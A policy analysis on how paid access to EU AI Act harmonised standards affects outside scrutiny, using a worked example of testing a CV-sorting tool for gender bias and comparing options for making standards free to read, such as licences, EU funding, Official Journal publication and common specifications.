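Paid access makes outside scrutiny of AI standards slower and more expensive, but seldom impossible. A funded NGO can usually afford a standard, but has more trouble with a licence that forbids sharing the file or a viewer that blocks copying. If it goes on to test a product, getting access to that product is often the hardest part. These conclusions rest on a few cases, because nobody appears to have surveyed researchers or campaigners about how the paywall affects their work on AI.

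### Checking, testing and challenging

Checking whether a standard does what the AI Act requires takes the full text, including Annex Z, which matches the standard's clauses to the Act. The European Commission does this using a public list of criteria that it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. An outsider who has the text can apply the same criteria. For instance, a clause requiring providers of CV-sorting tools to use "a suitable metric" would probably fail them.

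The price matters most before the Commission cites the standard, when an outsider can still argue against citation but has no clear right to read the text for free. After citation, viewing the standard on screen is enough to scrutinize it, but outsiders have a weaker way to challenge it. National governments and the European Parliament can object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. An NGO can't object formally, so it has to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

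A tester may need only a few clauses of a standard to test a product, but has to follow them exactly. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes standards as setting out requirements, test methods and documentation that others can audit and reproduce. To repeat a provider's test of a CV-sorting tool, an NGO must know which CVs to use, how to group the applicants and which errors to count. If it gets one condition wrong, the provider can dismiss the result as coming from a different test. The standard costs little compared with the test, but a viewer that blocks copying is a nuisance because someone has to retype formulas and tables into the test software.

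The text of a standard matters most when someone challenges a company's claim of conformity. Ducato (2023), in *Why Harmonised Standards Should Be Open*, repeats the Advocate General's point that restricted access makes it harder for interested parties to rebut the presumption of conformity. A complainant needs the relevant clause to argue that a product breaches the standard, and Annex Z to argue that the standard doesn't cover the requirement at issue. They can argue from test results alone that the product breaches the Act, but the company will reply that it followed the standard.

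The European AI & Society Fund (2024), which supports civil society work on AI, directs campaigners to the Act's rules on redress and to a public EU database. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Providers must register most Annex III systems in the database and include their declaration of conformity, which names the harmonised standards they applied. A complainant can therefore find out for free which standard a company relies on, but may have to pay or apply for access to read it. A ban on copying the standard does limited harm here, because a complaint can cite clauses by number and the authority can get its own copy.

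### Quoting, comparing and teaching

A journalist or researcher who has read a standard can normally quote short passages, since EU copyright law lets member states allow quotation for criticism or review. But their readers can't check the quotation against the surrounding text without getting the standard themselves. ISO charges for its standards but gives away their bibliographies, which can point researchers to other work but don't show what the standards require. *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis*, a 2019 literature review, drew references from several ISO security standards because their bibliographies were free.

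Comparing standards by software requires machine-readable files, so read-only access rules it out in practice. For example, a researcher might want to check whether all ten AI Act standards mean the same thing by "risk", since the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable partly because it uses that word in a different sense. Collecting every use of the term could take an afternoon with searchable files, but with a read-only viewer it might take a week or more of reading and retyping. Buying the files solves the technical problem, but a seller's ban on AI tools may still restrict the analysis.

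For teaching, the main obstacle is the single-user licence. Buying EN 18286 for 30 students would cost a total of €967 in Estonia or €4,494 in Germany. EU law lets teachers share extracts with their students on a secure network, although countries may give priority to licences sold for that purpose. Extracts are enough for a class on one clause, but not for an exercise in which students trace a requirement through the whole document. If the Commission's platform gives access only to the person who applied, each student would have to request free access separately.

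### An NGO examines a hiring system

Suppose that in 2028 an NGO suspects a CV-sorting tool of treating women unfairly. An employer lets the NGO run 2,000 invented CVs through the tool. All of them describe suitable candidates, and the two halves of 1,000 differ only in whether the names are men's or women's. The tool accepts 900 of the CVs with men's names and 800 of those with women's names, a gap far too large to be chance.

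How large this disparity looks depends on the measure. New York City's rules on hiring software use an "impact ratio", which divides a group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. Here the ratio is 80% divided by 90%, or 0.89, which is above the 0.8 that US employment law uses as a rule of thumb for adverse impact. But the tool rejected 20% of the suitable women and 10% of the suitable men, so a suitable woman was twice as likely as a suitable man to miss out on an interview.

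#### Without the standard

The NGO can publish both figures and complain to the authority, but it can't tell whether the provider should have compared rejection rates, what data it should have used, or how large a difference it should have investigated. If the provider replies that its tests followed the European standard on bias, the NGO can't judge the answer.

#### With the standard

If the standard requires providers to compare rejection rates among suitable candidates, the NGO can ask the authority to check the provider's records for that comparison. If the standard lets providers choose the measure, the NGO learns that the company may have complied despite the gap. It can then argue to the Commission and national governments, rather than the authority, that the standard falls short of the Act.

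It may also find no figure for recruitment. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission had asked JTC 21 only for "horizontal" standards, which apply across sectors. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) mentions two narrower documents on accuracy in preparation, one for computer vision and one for language tasks. The language document could help with software that reads CVs, but it may not deal with hiring.

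#### Obstacles that no standard removes

Several companies may have built a single hiring tool. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed the research on hiring software and compared the rules in the EU, New York City and Colorado. They describe systems in which one vendor's program reads the CV, another's ranks the candidates, and the employer sets the cut-off. For example, the first program might record a year of parental leave as a gap, the second might deduct three points for gaps, and the employer might reject everyone who scores below 70. Each company could show that its part works as designed. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if all the companies cooperated, none would see enough to audit the whole system.

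The employer might also have refused to help. The NGO could then send invented applications to real vacancies, but it would see only who got an interview, and a recruiter may have overruled the software. Even a successful test can go out of date if the vendor updates the tool before the authority looks at the complaint.

### What happened in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 gives a rough idea of what outsiders can do when detailed rules are free to read. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The rules require audits to calculate the impact ratio, so anyone can see what an audit should contain.

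Researchers used this to check on employers. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a study in which 5% of employers had posted the required reports, and an analysis of 116 audits that found missing demographic data and opaque methods. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes how Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the auditing company Eticas.ai, collected published audits and built software that applies the city's tests. DIN Media's terms on AI would make it risky to build such software from a purchased European standard.

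But free access to the rules did not produce much compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify whether an audit must cover the tool alone or the whole decision-making process around it. Vendors can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

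The comparison with Europe is loose, because New York's law differs from the AI Act in many ways besides the price of its text. The 5% figure is also hard to interpret, since outsiders often can't tell which employers use a tool that the law covers. Still, the New York studies are the best available evidence that public rules let outsiders find failures, and that someone else then has to act on those failures.

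### Documented cases and predictions

A few researchers have recorded how restricted access affected their own work on AI standards. Nannini, Smith and colleagues mapped the EU rules for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions with little human involvement, in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). They used the January 2026 drafts of seven main AI Act standards, but cited individual clauses only from the quality management draft, because it had been through public enquiry. Confidentiality rules covered the other six drafts, so the researchers described the subject of each and inferred from the Act what it would have to contain.

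Readers can check that reasoning against the Act, but they can't see whether the drafts deal with agents well. The drafts were confidential, so a bigger budget would not have provided access.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), an article on AI regulation, reports the purchase of all 14 AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022. They cost about $2,500, or nearly $180 each, which is a substantial expense for one article. Finding out which standards matter can also be difficult. The AI Standards Hub, a British project that tracks AI standards, writes that getting a clear picture of JTC 21's work used to require insider access, or piecing together fragments of minutes and draft work programmes. Some sources put the number of standards for the Act as high as 40, which the Hub says is wrong.

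None of these researchers gave up, but that is weak evidence that paid access doesn't prevent scrutiny, because a student who abandons a project over the price of a standard doesn't publish a paper about it.

Most other claims about harm are predictions. Ducato argues that people need access to standards in order to scrutinise and contest the rules, and that consumer groups need it to assess products. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* lists the lack of free access among the problems with harmonised standards. Both arguments rest on the legal role of standards, and neither includes a count of complaints or studies that the paywall prevented. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC, Europe's main consumer federation, asks for free access to harmonised standards and free participation in writing them. Better evidence may come after December 2027, when the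 rules for hiring software apply and people start to file complaints.

### Do standards settle questions of fundamental rights?

Access to standards matters more if they decide how much protection people get against discrimination. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, note that the EU had never used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. They argue that the EU shouldn't start doing so with the AI Act, because whether someone has suffered discrimination depends on context and is for a court to decide.

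Part of Gornet and Maxwell's argument is mathematical. Some definitions of fairness cannot be satisfied together. COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict reoffending, was unfair to African Americans by one measure and fair by another. Averages can also hide poor results for one group. Suppose one face recognition system makes errors on 6% of people in each of five ethnic groups, while another makes errors on 2% in four groups and 22% in the fifth. If the groups carry equal weight, both systems average 6%. Comparing the best and worst groups would expose the difference, but Gornet and Maxwell warn that this measure can change greatly when the test changes slightly. A committee that chooses between these measures is also deciding how much errors concentrated in one group should matter.

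They would let standards define the measures, vocabulary and procedures for managing risk. They think a standard should not specify which definition of fairness to use in a particular case, how much unfairness to tolerate, or how to trade fairness against performance. They compare a fairness threshold to an official level of acceptable discrimination.

Others object to standards bodies making the choice. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) writes that these bodies "seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy" to interpret fundamental rights. *Regulatory Markets* similarly argues that engineers can settle the details of riverboat boiler standards because everyone agrees that boilers shouldn't explode, whereas AI standards involve choices about values on which people disagree. Corporate Europe Observatory also rejects the idea that defining bias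 is a purely technical matter.

Courts still decide whether a product unlawfully discriminates, even if it meets a standard. EU and national laws against discrimination continue to apply, and the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's requirements, so a company that passed every test in the bias standard could still lose a discrimination case. Standards also can't change the Act's requirements. *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions* (2025) gives the example of a law that requires discrimination tests for a system's input data but not its output. A standard under that law could not necessarily require output tests.

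This reply is right about the law, but it assumes that cases reach a court. A rejected applicant who doesn't know how the software treated other people has little reason to sue. And if the standard doesn't require separate error rates for women and men, the company may never calculate them, so a judge will have less evidence.

Gornet and Maxwell's solution has a similar weakness. If a standard leaves the threshold open, the provider sets it first, and for hiring software the provider also assesses its own compliance. A regulator or judge gets involved only if somebody notices a problem. That may still be better than letting a committee fix an acceptable level of discrimination for the whole EU, but it works only if outsiders can see what the standard left open. Relying on courts therefore strengthens the case for access, since people who bring cases need to know what the provider had to test.

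### Is price the main obstacle?

For an organisation with staff and a budget, the price of standards is probably not the main obstacle. If the NGO in the hiring example paid a data scientist €400 a day for 40 days, the work would cost €16,000. One copy of all ten standards would add about 2% at the estimated Estonian price, or 9% at the German one. The main difficulties for the four groups that the EU funds to take part in standardisation are also time, participation costs and skills, although these groups follow the drafting from the inside and so are the least likely to need to buy the finished standards.

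Researchers who want more oversight often ask for other changes before cheaper standards. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on the digital society, recommends independent audits, audits that involve affected communities, repeated checks over a system's life, stronger rights of redress, and more seats for civil society and academics on standards committees, but it does not recommend making standards cheaper.

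Even if a standard costs little compared with the expertise needed to assess it, the price can deter people who don't yet know whether the standard is relevant. A journalist may have to spend €150 to find out that it doesn't answer their question. Students who can't afford to read standards are also less likely to become the experts that standards committees lack.

Outsiders can use a standard to scrutinize an AI system even if the company's technical files stay confidential, though this confidentiality is used as a second argument against free access. The Act gives the public no right to a provider's test results, but authorities can demand them, and public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask to see them. A complaint can point either to the right test. Some information is also public. The database entry for a hiring tool must include its instructions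 for use, which must declare the tool's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Someone with the standard can check whether the provider declared what it should have, without seeing any confidential files.

Standards bodies can also point out that a voluntary standard doesn't bind the public. A job applicant doesn't have to follow EN 18286 but is still affected by it, because the company can rely on it. The cigarette case showed that a test method can limit the arguments open to a health charity that never had to apply it, although that method, unlike EN 18286, was compulsory. The point about voluntary standards is stronger for ISO/IEC 42001, which has no legal effect under the AI Act. The case for free access to that standard rests on public interest in how companies manage AI, and a publisher can more reasonably ask readers to pay for it.

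## How could the standards be made free to read, and who would pay?

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would create online repositories where people can read standards for free. The European Parliament and the EU governments still have to agree on it. National standards bodies would lose some sales. The Court of Justice has already placed the costs of access on the EU, at least for standards that EU legislation makes mandatory. For the AI Act, the most useful arrangement would probably be an EU-funded licence that lets readers download the standards. The Commission could also write more of the rules itself and publish them freely, but it would have to find the engineering knowledge that standards committees now supply.

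### The October proposal

The new regulation would replace Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the current law on European standardisation. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes it as part of a package of three product laws known as the "European product act". The Commission finished its impact assessment at the end of May, according to *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* by KAN, which represents occupational safety interests in German standardisation.

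EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to write the Court's recent rulings into law and provide free access to "standards developed under EU law". The Commission reads those rulings broadly. Guillaume Roty, who heads its standards policy unit, told a hearing in March that, according to the Court, standards should be "public, free, and accessible". His remarks were recorded by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups.

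Readers now usually have to request a standard from the Commission by number and wait weeks. A repository would put the text online before anyone asked, which would come much closer to the "general" access that the Court required in the cigarette case.

The proposal would also require standards bodies to publish a list of all the stakeholders who help develop each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. For JTC 21, such a list could settle the argument about how many members work for companies, if it includes their employers and, for consultants, their clients.

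ΕΕΛΛΑΚ considers the most important change to be that the Commission could request standards from organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. EUbusiness describes a narrower change that would allow this for urgent or highly specialised needs. Either version could affect prices, because some standards bodies, such as the W3C for the web and the IETF for the internet, publish their work for free. If the Commission asked such a body for a future AI standard, the standard would be free to read.

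Another change would let companies use interim documents to support a claim of conformity while the full standard is still being prepared, which could create a new gap in public access. If a hiring software company relied on an interim document, a rejected applicant would have as much reason to read it as to read a finished standard, so the repositories should hold both.

The Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on the package on 15 October. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text. A smaller reform of product laws, Omnibus IV, took a year to go from the Commission's proposal in May 2025 to the provisional agreement listed in the Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus IV (Small mid-caps and digitalisation)* (2026). At that pace, the new regulation would have an agreed text in October 2027 and would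 still need formal adoption and a starting date. The AI Act's rules for hiring software apply from 2 December 2027, so the first people to complain under them probably can't rely on a repository being available.

### What a repository would need to contain

The phrase "standards developed under EU law" clearly fits EN 18286, the quality management standard, because CEN and CENELEC wrote it at the Commission's request. Excluding standards that the Commission cited before the repositories opened would be odd, because the new regulation would then give readers less than the toy safety judgment it is meant to codify.

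It is less clear whether the phrase covers normative references. If a European logging standard relied on ISO/IEC 24970, a repository that held only the European text would give readers only part of the rule. The legislators could avoid this by covering every normative reference in a cited standard, but they would then have to deal with owners outside the EU.

Format matters nearly as much as scope. CEN and CENELEC (2025) prefer the term "free readability", which they used in their response to the Commission's single market strategy, alongside a call to uphold copyright. If that means viewing on screen only, researchers, who need searchable files, will face the same main drawback with the repositories as with today's platform.

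In *Shaping the Future of European Standardization*, CEN and CENELEC also say that any wider access should protect the "integrity and traceability" of standards. This concern is reasonable, because an engineer who follows an altered or outdated copy could build an unsafe product. But legislation carries the same risk, and the EU deals with it by keeping an authentic version on its own site. Anyone can download the AI Act, and a lawyer who doubts a copy can check it against that version.

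A single repository run by the Commission would be easier to use than 34 national ones, each with its own registration form. National bodies could still supply translations and sell annotated editions.

### Who supports free access?

CEN and CENELEC, which speak for the national bodies that would lose the sales, don't oppose wider access outright, but they want "sustainable financing" to go with it. In their October press release, which Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026) carries in Italian, they support faster standardisation but warn that several elements of the proposal could weaken the system. Their main objection is to "parallel routes", meaning ways for a technical document to gain legal effect without passing through them.

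Large companies set out their views before the proposal appeared. In *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), DIGITALEUROPE, a federation of technology companies, saw no need for a full revision and blamed the system's problems on poor implementation. Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, asked for targeted improvements. BusinessEurope (2025), the main employers' federation, wanted legal clarity about the Court's rulings and gave the "utmost priority" to Europe's ability to adopt global standards.

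Small firms would save money if standards were free, but their representatives have focused on how much say these firms have in standardisation. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposed regulation could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. In December it joined two other groups in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which welcomes the proposal's aims and calls for stronger representation.

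Open-source groups are the most enthusiastic. OpenForum Europe, for which Adach writes, lists access to harmonised standards among the problems of the current system and expects open-source communities to benefit significantly. Many of these communities have no company to buy documents for them.

The consumer federation BEUC had already asked for free access. EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* recommends easier public access, along with money to help unions, small firms and civil society take part. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, focuses more on control over the content. *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, published by CEN and CENELEC, says the Commission should keep final responsibility for checking that standards respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also proposes replacing the outside consultants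 who now assess standards with a permanent team inside the Commission.

### Paying the owners for a licence

The simplest way to fund a repository is for the EU to buy the right to publish each standard. CEN and CENELEC would keep their copyright, and companies could still buy printed or annotated copies.

The cost depends on how many sales the free version replaces. Suppose each of CEN's 34 national members sells 100 copies a year of each of the ten AI Act standards, at an average of €80 before tax. Together they would earn €2.72 million a year. If people could view the free version but not download it, and a quarter of buyers stopped paying, the members would lose €680,000 a year. If free downloads ended all sales, they would lose the full €2.72 million. The EU and the European Free Trade Association already gave or committed €8.2 million to European standardisation in 2025, so they could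 afford to cover even the larger loss.

Buying out every harmonised standard is a much larger commitment. There are more than 3,600 of them, according to a Commission proposal reproduced by Europaudvalget (2025), the Danish parliament's committee on EU affairs. If each national member sold an average of five copies of each standard a year at €80, sales would total €49 million a year. At 20 copies, they would total €196 million. Legislators need sales figures for individual standards to narrow that range, and the EU could require those figures as a condition of payment.

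*Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (Bonini, 2026) reports that the proposal as a whole would save businesses €300 million a year. That saving is separate from the cost of free access, because the licence fees would be paid from public budgets.

Dividing the compensation among the standards bodies could be harder than raising it. DIN earns €140 before tax on a copy of EN 18286, and EVS, the Estonian body, earns €26. If each lost 400 sales, DIN would lose €56,000 and EVS €10,400. A flat payment per lost copy would overpay EVS, underpay DIN, or do both, but compensating each body at its own price would reward those that charge most. A fixed sum based on past sales would give no body a reason to raise its prices later.

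The EU would have to negotiate with CEN and CENELEC as the only possible seller, which normally leads to a high price. But their position is weak because the Court has already found an overriding public interest in disclosing cited standards. They have little prospect of keeping the text secret, though they can bargain over downloads and reuse, where their rights are stronger.

### Funding the work instead of the copies

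Governments could pay standards bodies to write harmonised standards and require free publication in return. This would suit new European standards well, since the parties could agree on the terms before drafting began. The same grants could pay for experts from equality bodies or universities, who get no help from a licence fee.

The drawback is that standards bodies would depend on annual budgets and a single funder, which charging for standards helps them avoid. Contracts lasting several years would reduce both risks, as would a rule that the funder can't reject a text that meets the request.

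Companies could fund free access through a fee for registering systems in the EU's database of high-risk AI. If providers registered 10,000 systems a year and paid €150 for each, about the current price of one German copy of EN 18286, the fees would raise €1.5 million a year. This would preserve the principle that those who profit from the standards pay for them. It would require a change in the law, and companies that don't use the standards could fairly object.

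Discounts would be cheaper still. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* already requires national bodies to help small businesses with special rates or cheaper bundles, and EU legislators could extend this to charities, students and journalists. However, a discounted standard is not free, so discounts could only supplement the access that the Court requires.

### Printing the standards in the Official Journal

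Advocate General Medina thought the full text of harmonised standards should be published in the Official Journal. This would be ideal for readers, who could search the text, copy it and read it in their own language without an account.

Translation would add to the cost. CEN works in English, French and German, so standards would need translating into the other 21 official EU languages. At €40 a page, translating a 55-page standard into all 21 would cost €46,200, and ten standards of that length would cost €462,000. Some national bodies will make translations anyway, which could lower the bill.

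Publishing the standards in the Official Journal carries more legal risk than a licence that only allows reading. If copyright turns out to protect harmonised standards, publishing them without the owners' consent could expose the EU to claims for compensation. Publishing them with consent would be another form of licence, probably a more expensive one, because CEN and its members would have little left to sell.

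### Common specifications

The Commission can avoid the copyright problem by adopting common specifications, which are free to read. These are more binding on companies than a cited standard in one respect, because under Article 41 of the AI Act, a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

The Commission can't adopt common specifications merely because a standard is expensive. Article 41 allows them only if standardisation has failed, for example through a missed deadline, and no cited standard covers the same requirements. JTC 21 missed its deadlines for standards on accuracy, so the first condition is probably easy to meet there. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the subject, it must repeal the matching common specifications. A paywalled standard could therefore replace a free text, unless a free repository of standards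 existed by then.

Writing a specification also takes expertise, and the Commission couldn't copy JTC 21's drafts without permission. To specify how to test CV-sorting software, for example, it would have to decide which errors to measure and how many CVs to use, then defend those choices against companies whose products failed. The public would pay for the research staff and outside contractors, whereas employers pay for most of the experts on JTC 21.

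Free publication doesn't guarantee an open drafting process either. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's national trade board, Kommerskollegium, would allow common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases and asks for clearer safeguards on transparency and inclusiveness. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ also wants them to remain a last resort, and worries that the October proposal and Omnibus IV set out different procedures. The title of Omnibus IV doesn't list the AI Act among the regulations it amends, so for now Article 41 of the Act governs common specifications on AI.

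### The free Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is an example of detailed AI rules that were free to read from the start. The Commission published it in July 2025, about nine months after work began. Independent experts wrote it with comments from around 1,000 participants, and successive drafts appeared online. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anyone can download it and compare its commitments with the safety policies that AI companies publish. Researchers can't do this as easily with JTC 21's standards at any stage.

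The comparison is slightly too favourable to the code. The code didn't need approval from national standards bodies, and it could leave more to a company's judgement than a good test standard should. For example, a commitment to assess risks before releasing a model is quicker to write than a test that gives the same result in two laboratories. The code also provides no presumption of conformity.

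Free guidance from the Commission could explain the standards for high-risk systems in plain language, with worked examples. This would help an applicant who wants to know what kind of test to ask about, but a dispute over whether the provider carried out the right test would still require the standard itself.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Main cost | Main legal difficulty | Value to a researcher |
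|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and repository | Payments to owners | Agreement on price and copying, especially with ISO and the IEC | High with downloads, moderate with viewing only |
| Public funding of drafting | Long-term grants | Few problems for new European texts, but no control over older or international ones | High if the contract requires free files |
| Official Journal | Payments to owners and translation | Copyright, unless the owners agree | Very high |
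| Common specifications | Experts and testing | Strict conditions for adoption, and repeal once a standard replaces them | Very high while they last |
| Guidance and codes | Drafting and consultation | Low | Good for general duties, poor for exact tests |

A licence for the ten AI Act standards could start sooner than the other full solutions, because it doesn't require anyone to rewrite them. The EU could add grants for later editions. Common specifications make sense where JTC 21 fails to produce an adequate standard, but they are a roundabout way to make standards free to read.

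### Would ISO and the IEC withhold their texts?

Europe adopts ISO and IEC standards under the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements. CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping the Future* (2025) calls these agreements "crucial instruments" and says the new regulation should strengthen them. If free access in the EU reduced sales of standards worldwide, ISO and the IEC might refuse to let CEN and CENELEC use their texts in harmonised standards.

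Differences between international and European standards could be expensive for companies. Suppose an international standard required a hiring software provider to log every change to its ranking model, while a European standard required it to log every ranking. A company selling in Germany and Japan would have to build and check two logging systems, or follow both standards everywhere. This would burden a small firm more than a large one, which helps explain why business groups care so much about international alignment.

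ISO and the IEC take the threat to their income seriously enough to have sued the Commission over its release of their standards. So far, though, they have not stopped Europe from adopting their standards. CEN and CENELEC's European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2026, two years after the toy ruling. This is only partly reassuring, because the Commission hasn't cited that edition under the AI Act. A harder test of their willingness to allow adoption will come when CEN and CENELEC want to use an ISO/IEC text in a standard that the Commission is going to cite.

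ISO and the IEC would also lose by withholding their texts. DIN, AFNOR and other European members pay fees to ISO, send experts to its committees and vote on its standards. They would have less reason to do so if they couldn't use the results under EU law. A standard is also less attractive to companies elsewhere if it isn't used in Europe. A fair licence fee would probably suit ISO better than a break with some of its most active members.

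The EU has its own reason to keep its standards in line with international ones. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. The EU can justify a different AI standard when the international one doesn't fit the AI Act, but it would have more trouble defending one written only to save a licence fee.

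Some of the divergence between European and international AI standards has nothing to do with free access. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 because ISO/IEC 42001 has different aims from the Act, and it would have needed to do so even if ISO/IEC 42001 had been free to read. Harmes-Liedtke described an apparent halt in citing European editions of ISO texts, which is also the Commission's decision. If the halt continues, European and international standards could diverge even if ISO and the IEC never withhold anything.

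The EU could limit the risk by offering downloads of standards written in Europe, but only on-screen reading of those based on international texts until it agrees on a licence with ISO and the IEC. EN 18286 would need permission for at most the definitions it takes from ISO documents, so the EU could release it before reaching a worldwide agreement.
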